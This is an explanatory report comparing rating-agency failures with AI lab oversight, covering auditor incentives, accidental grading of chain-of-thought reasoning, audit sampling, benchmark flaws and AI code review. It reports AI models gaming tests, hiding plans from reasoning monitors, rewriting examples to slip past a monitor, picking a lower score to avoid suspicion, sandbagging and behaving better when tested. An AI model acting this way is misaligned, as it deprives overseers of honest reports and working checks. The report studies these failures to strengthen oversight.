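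But the defence of an honest mistake about house prices fits the original models better than what the agencies did later. It does not explain why they left old ratings in place after correcting the models, or why they spent so little on testing. In a 2017 settlement with federal and state authorities, Moody's acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it published. S&P had settled similar claims in 2015 for $1.375 billion, without admitting it broke the law.

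Payment by the issuer therefore seems to do the most damage when a few issuers bring most of the business and outsiders cannot easily tell when an agency has given in to them. This was true of mortgage securities, where a handful of banks brought most of the deals and each could take a great deal of business elsewhere. Ordinary bonds are different because thousands of companies issue them and outsiders can read those companies' accounts.

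### What the reforms changed

A 2006 law required rating agencies to register with the SEC but barred the SEC from regulating how they reached their ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept that bar and added yearly inspections with a public summary, first published as SEC (2011). Later rules kept sales staff out of rating decisions and made the agencies publish their track records in a standard format.

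Issuers still pay the agencies that rate their bonds. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured bond, so that the bank could no longer choose its own. The final law, Dodd-Frank, replaced this with a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. Insurance Journal (2011) noted that Dodd-Frank had done little about the conflict of interest, and that the Senate investigators wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by accuracy.

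The SEC also tried to encourage second opinions. Banks that hire one agency to rate a structured bond must make the same data available to competing agencies, which can then publish a rating without being hired. Few have done so, because nobody pays them for the work.

Competition soon affected ratings again. In 2011 S&P loosened its method for rating some bonds backed by commercial property loans, to win back business, and did not properly tell investors. In 2015 it paid over $58 million to settle the SEC's charges and agreed not to rate that type of bond for a year. The inspections at least gave the SEC a better chance of catching such changes, and it caught this one while the bonds were still paying, whereas it had caught none before 2007.

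### Auditors paid by AI labs

AI audits would resemble mortgage ratings more than corporate ratings. An auditor that earned equal income from each of the six companies in the White House Accord would lose a sixth of its income if one client left. The evidence behind an audit is also mostly confidential, so a reader could not tell a careful report from a lenient one.

Investors who relied on a bad mortgage rating would eventually lose money and could sue the rating agency. Users of an AI model do not buy an audit report and may never learn that it was wrong. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and that arrangement has worked better than mortgage ratings, despite some disasters. Investors can sue those auditors, and after the Enron scandal Congress created an outside board to inspect their work.

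AI audits could fairly easily avoid several features of the mortgage business. A lab should owe the auditor its full fee whatever the report concludes, because rating agencies earned most of their money only by issuing ratings, which gave them a strong reason to issue them. The lab should also have to disclose every auditor it consulted, including any it dropped after seeing a draft. Otherwise it could publish only the most favourable opinion, as the banks did.

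Banks also had access to the agencies' models, so they could adjust a pool of loans until it just qualified for the rating they wanted. An AI lab that knew its auditor's tests in advance could similarly tune a model to pass them. The auditor would need to keep some tests secret and change them between audits, which is harder if it has also been advising the lab on how to pass.

None of these rules would stop a lab from replacing an auditor it found too strict. The board that the Senate voted for in 2010 would have directly addressed the same problem in credit ratings. An AI version could collect fees from all the labs, assign each one an auditor and decide whether to renew that auditor's appointment. Auditors would then have a reason to please the board instead of the lab, and the board could judge them partly on how many serious problems came to light after they had found nothing wrong.

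## Training and measurement errors at AI labs that went unnoticed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that the software scoring their models during training had accidentally received text the labs try to keep from it. No missed payment or outside victim had exposed these errors.

### Why labs leave a model's reasoning ungraded

Labs train their most capable models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software called the reward function scores the attempt (called an episode), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For a programming task, the reward function may run the code and count how many tests it passes. For a written report, it may use a second model, called a grader or preference model, to judge the quality.

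Training reinforces whatever tends to accompany a high score, whether or not the designers wanted it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

Many models write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem, before they answer or act. OpenAI says that training teaches its models to refine this thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The text is also useful for safety, because a model that is about to cheat often writes down the plan first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations to measure how well a second model could predict facts about the first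 model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated. In almost every setting, the second model did much better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final answer. When asked afterwards whether they had done anything dubious, models revealed less in their replies than in the reasoning they wrote before replying.

Suppose a model sometimes cheats on programming tasks by editing the test file so that the test passes, and first writes in its reasoning that it will do this. A reward function that takes the reasoning into account will give that attempt a low score. The model can avoid the low score by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it, and the training process may reward both equally. The lab could end up with a model that cheats as often as before but whose reasoning no longer shows it. Banks did something similar, but on purpose, when they tuned pools of loans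 to the rating agencies' models.

Labs therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its Claude Opus 4.5 documentation to make clear that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought.

### Two errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, disclosed an exception. Because of a technical error, the reward had taken the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Most of these episodes came late in training, and all involved a simulated user who asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

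Two months later Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

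The February disclosure was therefore badly incomplete. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, but if the share for Opus 4.6 was similar, the true exposure was at least 800 times what it had published. Anthropic had already found one leak of this kind, but that did not lead it to find the larger one in time to correct the February document.

An undiscovered error can also mislead people who are trying to explain something else. The February document describes a test in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons why its newer models did not reliably mention such tasks. It had trained them partly on reasoning text from earlier models, and they sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their answers,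 where the reward could affect it. The larger exposure was a third possible reason, which nobody reading the document in February could have considered, though it may have had nothing to do with the drop.

Outside reviewers would also have had trouble finding the error. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and received some evidence that the company had not published. METR's public sources were that report, the system card, outside research and its own tests of Anthropic's models. The system card mentioned only the smaller error, and testing a finished model is an indirect way to look for a fault in the code that scored it during training.

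Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. On the side-task test, Mythos Preview escaped detection in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic still considers this ability low, and has moderate confidence that its monitoring will be reliable in most situations. It rated the overall risk from the model as very low, though higher than for previous models. It conceded that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

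When Anthropic wanted to measure how well Mythos Preview could keep a secret, it chose not to train the model to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, because it expected such training to make the model unrealistically good at hiding things.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also retrained the base model on 11,000 maths transcripts, once with the original reasoning and once with a paraphrase. The two versions performed about equally well, so the original wording probably contained no hidden code that the model needed. But the main worry about graded reasoning is that the model stops writing certain thoughts down, and this test could not show whether that had happened, because a paraphrase only rewords what is already in the text.

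### OpenAI's search of old training runs

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a grader has access to the chain of thought. When it ran the system on past training, it found that graders had mistakenly received the chain of thought in some of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers at Redwood Research, who published their assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

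OpenAI concluded that exposing the reasoning to graders was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of how much a monitor can learn from the chain of thought stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one of these exposed more samples than the training of any affected released model did, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

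Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its remaining concern is mainly about rare thoughts. Suppose that a model mentioned wanting power in one in 1,000 of the exposed attempts, and that the grader marked down only those. OpenAI's overall measures would hardly change, but the model could still learn to leave such remarks out, and OpenAI would lose some of the evidence it would most want. Redwood puts the chance that the exposure suppressed something like this at about 3%. Even then, it expects that the model's reasoning would usually still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out.

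In this example the grader would have penalised 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, which is ten times too high.) Redwood argues that a lab's training runs are so large that even such a tiny fraction could exceed all the training in almost any published experiment on the question. The corrected figure makes this less certain. OpenAI could settle it by disclosing the size of its training runs, but that information is commercially sensitive.

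In its first draft, Redwood struggled to evaluate some key claims in OpenAI's post because OpenAI had left out crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to the post, so showing a draft to an outside critic improved the argument. Redwood still says that the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI was selecting its evidence, so readers still have to trust the company.

OpenAI also finds a different result reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which reasoning models almost always failed when they had to control their chain of thought deliberately. This makes it less likely that a current model could hide a plan. It is weaker evidence that accidentally grading the chain of thought is harmless, because training can change what a model habitually writes even if the model can't change it deliberately.

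An airline can remove a faulty sensor from an aircraft, but a lab that corrects its reward code may still have to deal with the effects of earlier models. Both companies train new models partly on text from older ones, so a habit of incomplete reasoning could pass from one model to the next. Anthropic traces one such line of models back to ones whose training included some incentive to leave harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood thinks this inheritance, or the effect of grading the final answers, may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

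### Did the exposed reasoning affect the reward?

Much of the exposure of models' reasoning to reward code at Anthropic may well have done no harm. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Programs can often check the results of office work, computer use and science problems in this way. If the reward code received the reasoning and ignored it, the error was careless but put no pressure on the model to write its reasoning differently.

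However, Anthropic says that the reasoning reached preference models in some cases. A preference model scores all the text it receives, so it could easily give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning states a plan to cut corners. The harm therefore depends largely on how many of the exposed episodes went to a preference model and how much the reasoning affected the scores.

A lab can test whether the reward depends on the reasoning by taking a finished attempt, replacing only the reasoning with different text, and scoring the attempt again. If the score never changes over many trials, the reward probably ignores the reasoning.

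OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that did not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. Redwood points out that if those last two disagreed, say, 3% of the time, the comparison could not rule out that the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. A finding of "no effect" is hard to interpret unless the lab also states how small an effect it could have found.

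### How many samples an audit needs

Suppose an inspector audits training by drawing episodes at random and reading exactly what the reward function received in each. If a share p of episodes has a fault, and the inspector always recognises it, the inspector will find it in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples reveal it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
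|---|---|---|
| 8%, as for Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the smaller error in Opus 4.6 | 1% | About 30,000 |

If reviewing each sample takes five minutes, reviewing 100 takes about one working day. That audit would almost certainly have found the larger error at Anthropic, and doing it on Opus 4.6 could have kept the error out of Mythos Preview. Finding the smaller error the same way would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

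A lab can also use the formula to report an audit that finds nothing. After 100 clean samples, it can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than about 3% of episodes, but it cannot say that the fault is absent. Reporting that "a random audit found no problems" is nearly useless without the number of samples.

These figures all assume that the inspector knows what to look for. An inspector who doesn't know that the reasoning should be missing may not notice when it is there. If inspectors recognise only one in 20 of the faulty samples they check, the chance of finding the 8% error in 100 samples falls from 99.98% to 33%. So a lab needs to estimate how often its inspectors, human or automated, recognise the faulty samples they check.

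A lab can test its monitoring by giving it faults on purpose. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor with realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of the examples often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had caught. With access to the monitor's reasoning and up to 50 attempts per example, the model got about 40% of them below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

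Anthropic explains how it got these detection probabilities, but it has no such figure for the check it runs on training tasks before using them. That check found numerous problems, and Anthropic knows that it also missed some. The 90% detection rate also applies only to the kinds of fault planted in the test, so it would cover exposed reasoning only if someone had already thought that the reasoning might be exposed and planted a case of it.

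Reading a few episodes of every task type is often better than simple random sampling. An error in the scoring code for one type will probably affect most or all episodes of that type, so an inspector who reads a few of them can find it even if the type is very rare. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 occurred only in requests for long reports on misuse. If it affected most of those episodes, a few samples from that group would have been enough to find it, instead of 30,000 from the whole run.

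For a fault that a lab can define precisely, a program that searches every record works better than random audits, and OpenAI's detector is an example. Anthropic also used a machine search to look for further cases of its agents reaching the internet during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Random audits remain useful for faults that nobody has thought to define, because a person who reads a whole record may notice something odd.

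Anthropic has run at least one audit of roughly this kind. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, including partly trained versions, to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Another Claude model graded the transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. The rate of explicit sandbagging is probably below 0.3% if the grader detects every case, and below 0.6% if it detects half. A grader from the same model family may detect fewer cases than an unrelated one.

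None of this shows verification erosion in the strict sense, because there is no sign that either lab once audited its reward inputs and then stopped. Anthropic had a written practice but no check reliable enough to detect that 8% of its training departed from it. Similarly, the rating agencies relied on loan files they had never verified. Factories have long used sampling arithmetic to decide how many items in a batch to inspect, and the same arithmetic applies directly to AI labs. Labs even have an advantage over factories, because inspecting a stored training record does not damage it or hold up production.

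### Errors in the benchmarks

A lab can train a model correctly and still misjudge it if the test is wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a standard way of scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for programming. Human engineers checked that each of its 500 problems could be solved.

In February 2026, about 18 months later, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

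A model that solved every problem but failed all the flawed tests would score about 84%. Earlier that month, Anthropic had listed scores of 80.8% for Opus 4.6, 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Differences of less than a point mean little when at least 16% of the problems have faulty tests. Many people had used the benchmark to compare models in the meantime, and the scores had looked reasonable.

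Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had similar trouble with FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. By then, the hardest tier had been in use for about eleven months.

With a fault rate of 42%, a random sample of ten problems has a 99.6% chance of including a faulty one. Recognising it is harder, because few people can solve these problems and a wrong official answer may look as plausible as a right one. SWE-bench Verified is an even clearer case. Engineers reviewed every problem before release and still missed the flawed tests, so they needed a better way to recognise a bad test rather than a larger sample.

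OpenAI's method of reviewing the problems that models fail is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but it will miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those and nobody has a reason to look at them again. Lenient tests are the greater concern for a lab that wants to know whether its models are safe. Auditing a random sample of passes as well would give the lab some chance of finding them.

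Some measurement errors turn out to be minor. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found 11 more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find facts online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, Opus 4.6 still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic recorded the change in a public changelog.

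### Tests that the model recognises

Shlegeris worries that a model may behave better under inspection, which depends on evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Such awareness can hide a failure even when the lab tests often, scores the results correctly and reads all of them.

Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity instead of its text, to check whether Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that they found signs of this in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed all of these cases.

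To measure how much suspecting a test improves a model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness and reran its tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse. The effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited. Anthropic concludes that the risk of evaluation awareness undermining its assessment is low, but it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests.

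In at least one recorded case, a model chose which test result to submit in order to avoid suspicion. Mythos Preview had several submissions for an evaluation of AI research skills, all of them unfairly good, and deliberately chose one with a lower score to look less suspicious. Anthropic found this in a single transcript and remains moderately confident that such behaviour did not distort its other evaluations.

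Some products in older industries could recognise a test, but only because people designed them to. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to control their emissions properly when the software detected a laboratory test. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Anthropic relies mainly on the equivalent of a road test, monitoring its models during real work inside the company. This has already proved useful, because the most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview came to light in internal use, not in the company's evaluations.

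Evaluation awareness also limits what a random audit can show. The formula for detection probability assumes that a fault is as common in the sample as in the work the lab cares about. If a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, 30,000 clean test transcripts put no upper bound on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. The auditor should also sample ordinary work, but that is possible only once the model is in use, and Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally.

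## Code review when AI writes most of the code

The error that exposed Claude's reasoning to its graders was a fault in Anthropic's code. Code review is the standard way software companies catch such faults. An engineer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads and approves it before the company merges it into the shared codebase. AI agents now write changes much faster than people can carefully read them.

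### What Anthropic's figures measure

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

The eightfold figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither figure shows how much of the new code a person read closely, or how many defects it contained. Anthropic believes Claude's code was worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and about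 as good by mid-2026. Its staff do not all agree, and the report gives no defect rate that could resolve the disagreement.

A reviewer built on Claude now reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, though someone would still have had to act on the warnings. Those bugs had passed Anthropic's checks at the time, so the test is a reasonable guide to what a second reviewer adds. But it covers only bugs that caused an incident on the website, and the exposed reasoning caused none. Anthropic also says its own engineers wrote that code, so the result does not show how well Claude finds bugs in code that Claude wrote.

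Anthropic began selling a version of this reviewer in March. The announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), reports that 16% of Anthropic's pull requests got substantive comments before the reviewer was introduced and 54% did with it running. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms, and a reviewer that raises very few of them can still miss most of the bugs. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, and a person still has to approve the change.

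### Why faster coding puts pressure on review

Amdahl's law, from computing, describes how the part of a process that doesn't get faster limits the speedup of the whole. If review takes a share r of the time needed to produce a change, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s) times faster. With review at 20% and the rest ten times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the process would be only five times faster.

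With the same numbers, review grows from 20% of the cycle to 71%, although the reviewers work exactly as fast as before. Halving their time used to shorten the cycle by 10%, and now it shortens it by 36%, so a company would start to resent its reviewers. AI therefore makes the burden of review, the first link in the chain of erosion, much more noticeable without changing the review itself.

### How many defects get through

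Suppose output rises eightfold, while the number of defects per line and the share that human reviewers catch stay the same. Eight times as many defects then get through. If a second reviewer stops a third of these, about 5.3 times as many as before (8 × 2/3) still get through. The second reviewer would have to stop seven eighths of them to keep the number at its original level.

AI reviewers are getting closer to that. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes to public software projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The AI reviewer was not told that there was a bug, and a bug counted as caught if one of the reviewer's top five comments identified it. The best model caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.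 The lower figure is the relevant one here because human reviewers had missed those bugs.

| Share of escaping defects that the second reviewer stops | Defects that still get through if output rises eightfold | Growth in output that would keep defects level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 times as many | None |
| One third (Anthropic's past incidents) | 5.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 64.2% (best model on public code) | 2.9 times | 2.8 times |
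| Seven eighths | No change | 8 times |

By this arithmetic, Anthropic's automated reviewer would justify merging about 50% more code, not 700% more. This estimate is too strict if much of the extra code is unimportant or removes old defects. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. If real output rose only fourfold, the reviewer would need to catch three quarters of the defects that would otherwise escape.

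In another respect the arithmetic is much too optimistic, because it depends on people reviewing eight times as much code without missing a larger share of the defects. If a team's code contains 100 defects a month and reviewers catch 60, 40 get through. At eight times the output there are 800 defects. If the reviewers can read only as much code as they used to, they still catch 60, and 740 get through, more than 18 times as many as before. An AI reviewer that stops a third of those still leaves about 12 times as many as before.

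The models are improving quickly. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the best score on all the bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. Another gain of that size would bring the best model to roughly the seven eighths needed, at least on public code. On 800 similar tasks from a large company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs couldn't be recognised without knowing the rest of the system. AI labs' code is also private and large. The reviewers also did worse on large, mixed changes, and sometimes believed a misleading description of what a change did.

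### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to human review comes from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level on the main estimate, while the company's unadjusted average doubled.

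| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. By a rough estimate from these figures and the shares in the table, reviewers wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is slightly more per person. Yet the share of pull requests that received such comments nearly halved, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

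Reviewers coped mainly by approving more pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading of a good change, so it doesn't always indicate a poor review. But the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reading them all properly would have taken more than twice as long.

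He and colleagues found little sign that more bad code was getting through, as it should have if verification had simply eroded. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, not especially busy with repairs.

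One explanation is that the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. Another is that people never caught much. Bristowe's *Code review is theater now* quotes Jez Humble, a writer on software delivery, joking that code reviews "have always involved a lot of theater". If human review was already that weak, the company lost less than its coverage figures suggest.

The measures may also be too coarse. Developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They looked for repairs only within two weeks, and they had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. Their results therefore rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. The review trends also come from a single company with unlimited budgets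 for AI tools, and there was no comparison group.

### Backlogs and outages at other companies

Other companies describe the same backlog. At Salesforce, engineers wrote code faster with AI but pull requests took longer to get through, and the company redesigned its review process. Google Cloud says the bottleneck moved to the people who review, test and integrate the code. The median wait for a first review across Cloudflare's internal projects was often several hours, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Cloudflare now runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on each change. They can approve clean code and block a merge, so they have more authority than Anthropic gave its reviewer.

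Economists have found the bottleneck in larger datasets. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff read their results as support for his view that companies produce code faster than developers can read it (*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, 2026). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that gains in writing code shrink by the time companies release software. Coding activity rose by up to 180% but releases by only 30% (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*).

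Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so neither replaces the other well. In a standard production function with that elasticity, if the two start out equally important, unlimited AI effort with no extra human effort raises output by only 26%. This limit is like Amdahl's law, but stricter. The estimate is partly reassuring about the erosion of verification, because releases should have risen more if companies were approving everything without careful review.

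The evidence that unreviewed AI code causes outages is weak. In March 2026 the Financial Times saw an Amazon briefing note that listed the use of generative AI among the "contributing factors" in several outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code, according to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026). The large Amazon Web Services disruption of October 2025 began with a timing fault in automated network management, and Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, warns that blaming every outage on a language model hides the real cause.

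Some vendors publish much more alarming figures. Bristowe cites an analysis by the analytics company Faros AI in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. That increase is hard to reconcile with the flat revert rates that He and colleagues found. Both Faros AI and Bristowe's employer, which makes deployment software, sell tools to software teams worried about such problems.

A failure at Microsoft in November 2026 is more informative, although Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with it. In July the company had released a fix for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 products. The fix had a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, but it ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred (Woodruff, 2026, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*). A study that looked for repairs within two weeks would have counted the fix as a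 good change.

### Does the growing load set AI labs apart?

NASA and Boeing chose to weaken their checks, and in both cases somebody could have refused. Marshall's safety workforce shrank, and Boeing removed 2,000 hours of regression testing. The company that He and colleagues studied added reviewers, and each reviewer did slightly more real reviewing, but the share of its code that people examined still fell by almost half. The third difference is therefore real, though the rating agencies had already faced a similar surge in securities to rate.

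The difference is more in how erosion starts than in how it ends. Late in the study, the company reduced delays by sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so by then someone was choosing to do without a human reader. Substantive human review never returned to its old speed. The slowest tenth of changes in that queue took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

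A lab could easily miss the early part of this process, because the number of reviewers, the hours they work and the comments they write may all be rising. A rule that a person must approve each change does not help much, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. The lab would need to track the share of changes that somebody read closely, and to track it separately for the code where a mistake would matter most.

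### Replacing reading with tests and staged release

Many engineers think that reading every line was never the best way to find bugs, and that companies should stop doing it. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, argues for sorting changes by risk. A routine update to an outside library can merge automatically if it passes its tests, and reviewers can spot-check code cleanup that does not change what the program does. They should closely read changes in behaviour, changes to shared code and anything that is hard to undo. On this view, a team that does not trust its tests enough to merge trivial changes has a testing problem. Danjou's company sells software that automates merging, but the argument does not depend on that. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, similarly says that the right amount of review depends on what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be used and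 how many people need to understand it.

Staged release adds another check after merging, and it can catch bugs that a reviewer might miss even after an hour with the code. A company gives the new version to a small share of users and watches for trouble before giving it to the rest. If a bug spoils one session in 1,000 and the first 1% of users start 10,000 sessions a day, it will spoil about ten sessions on the first day. The company can then withdraw the change before the other 99% of users receive it.

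An error at Anthropic both supports this argument and shows its limits. On 26 March 2026 the company released a change to its coding tool that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users noticed a problem, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

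Close reading missed the bug, so it would be odd to make it the standard that tests have to match. But the tests missed it too, as did Anthropic's own use of the product, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now plans longer trial periods and gradual release for any change that could make the model less capable. It also reran its AI reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

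In the same month, Anthropic added an instruction that told Claude to write shorter answers, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. The added tests revealed the problem, but only once somebody suspected it and knew roughly where to look.

Staged release and monitoring only catch failures that somebody can see. Users complain when a coding tool becomes forgetful, but the reward code that received Claude's reasoning caused no crashes or complaints, so a gradual rollout would not have revealed the mistake. The same is true of a mistake in an evaluation that makes a model look safer than it is. Such mistakes are also hard to undo once they have affected a trained model. The opposing view is therefore mostly wrong about the software that trains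 and tests a lab's models, though mostly right about the lab's website, and by Danjou's own criteria people should still read the training and testing code closely.

### Limiting output to what people can check

The remaining option is to slow down. If reviewers can read 100 changes a week and agents submit 800, the backlog grows by 700 a week, and after four weeks the reviewers have 28 weeks of reading to do. No company will tolerate that for long. It can hire more reviewers, automate the reviewing, let reviewers skim, or accept fewer changes.

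The FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX. A cap on code would be easier to enforce, because the software that merges changes can refuse any that haven't been reviewed. Cloudflare's merge software already blocks changes with serious problems. But a cap on code would be harder to define, because a pull request may alter one word or 1,000 lines, whereas every 737 needs about the same amount of inspection. If a lab capped the number of pull requests, its agents could submit longer ones.

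A cap on all output would also put a lab at a large disadvantage. A lab that let output grow only as fast as its AI reviewer justified would get 1.5 times as much code where a rival got eight times as much, and would be under constant pressure to raise the limit. Anthropic and Cloudflare both responded to their backlogs by adding AI reviewers.

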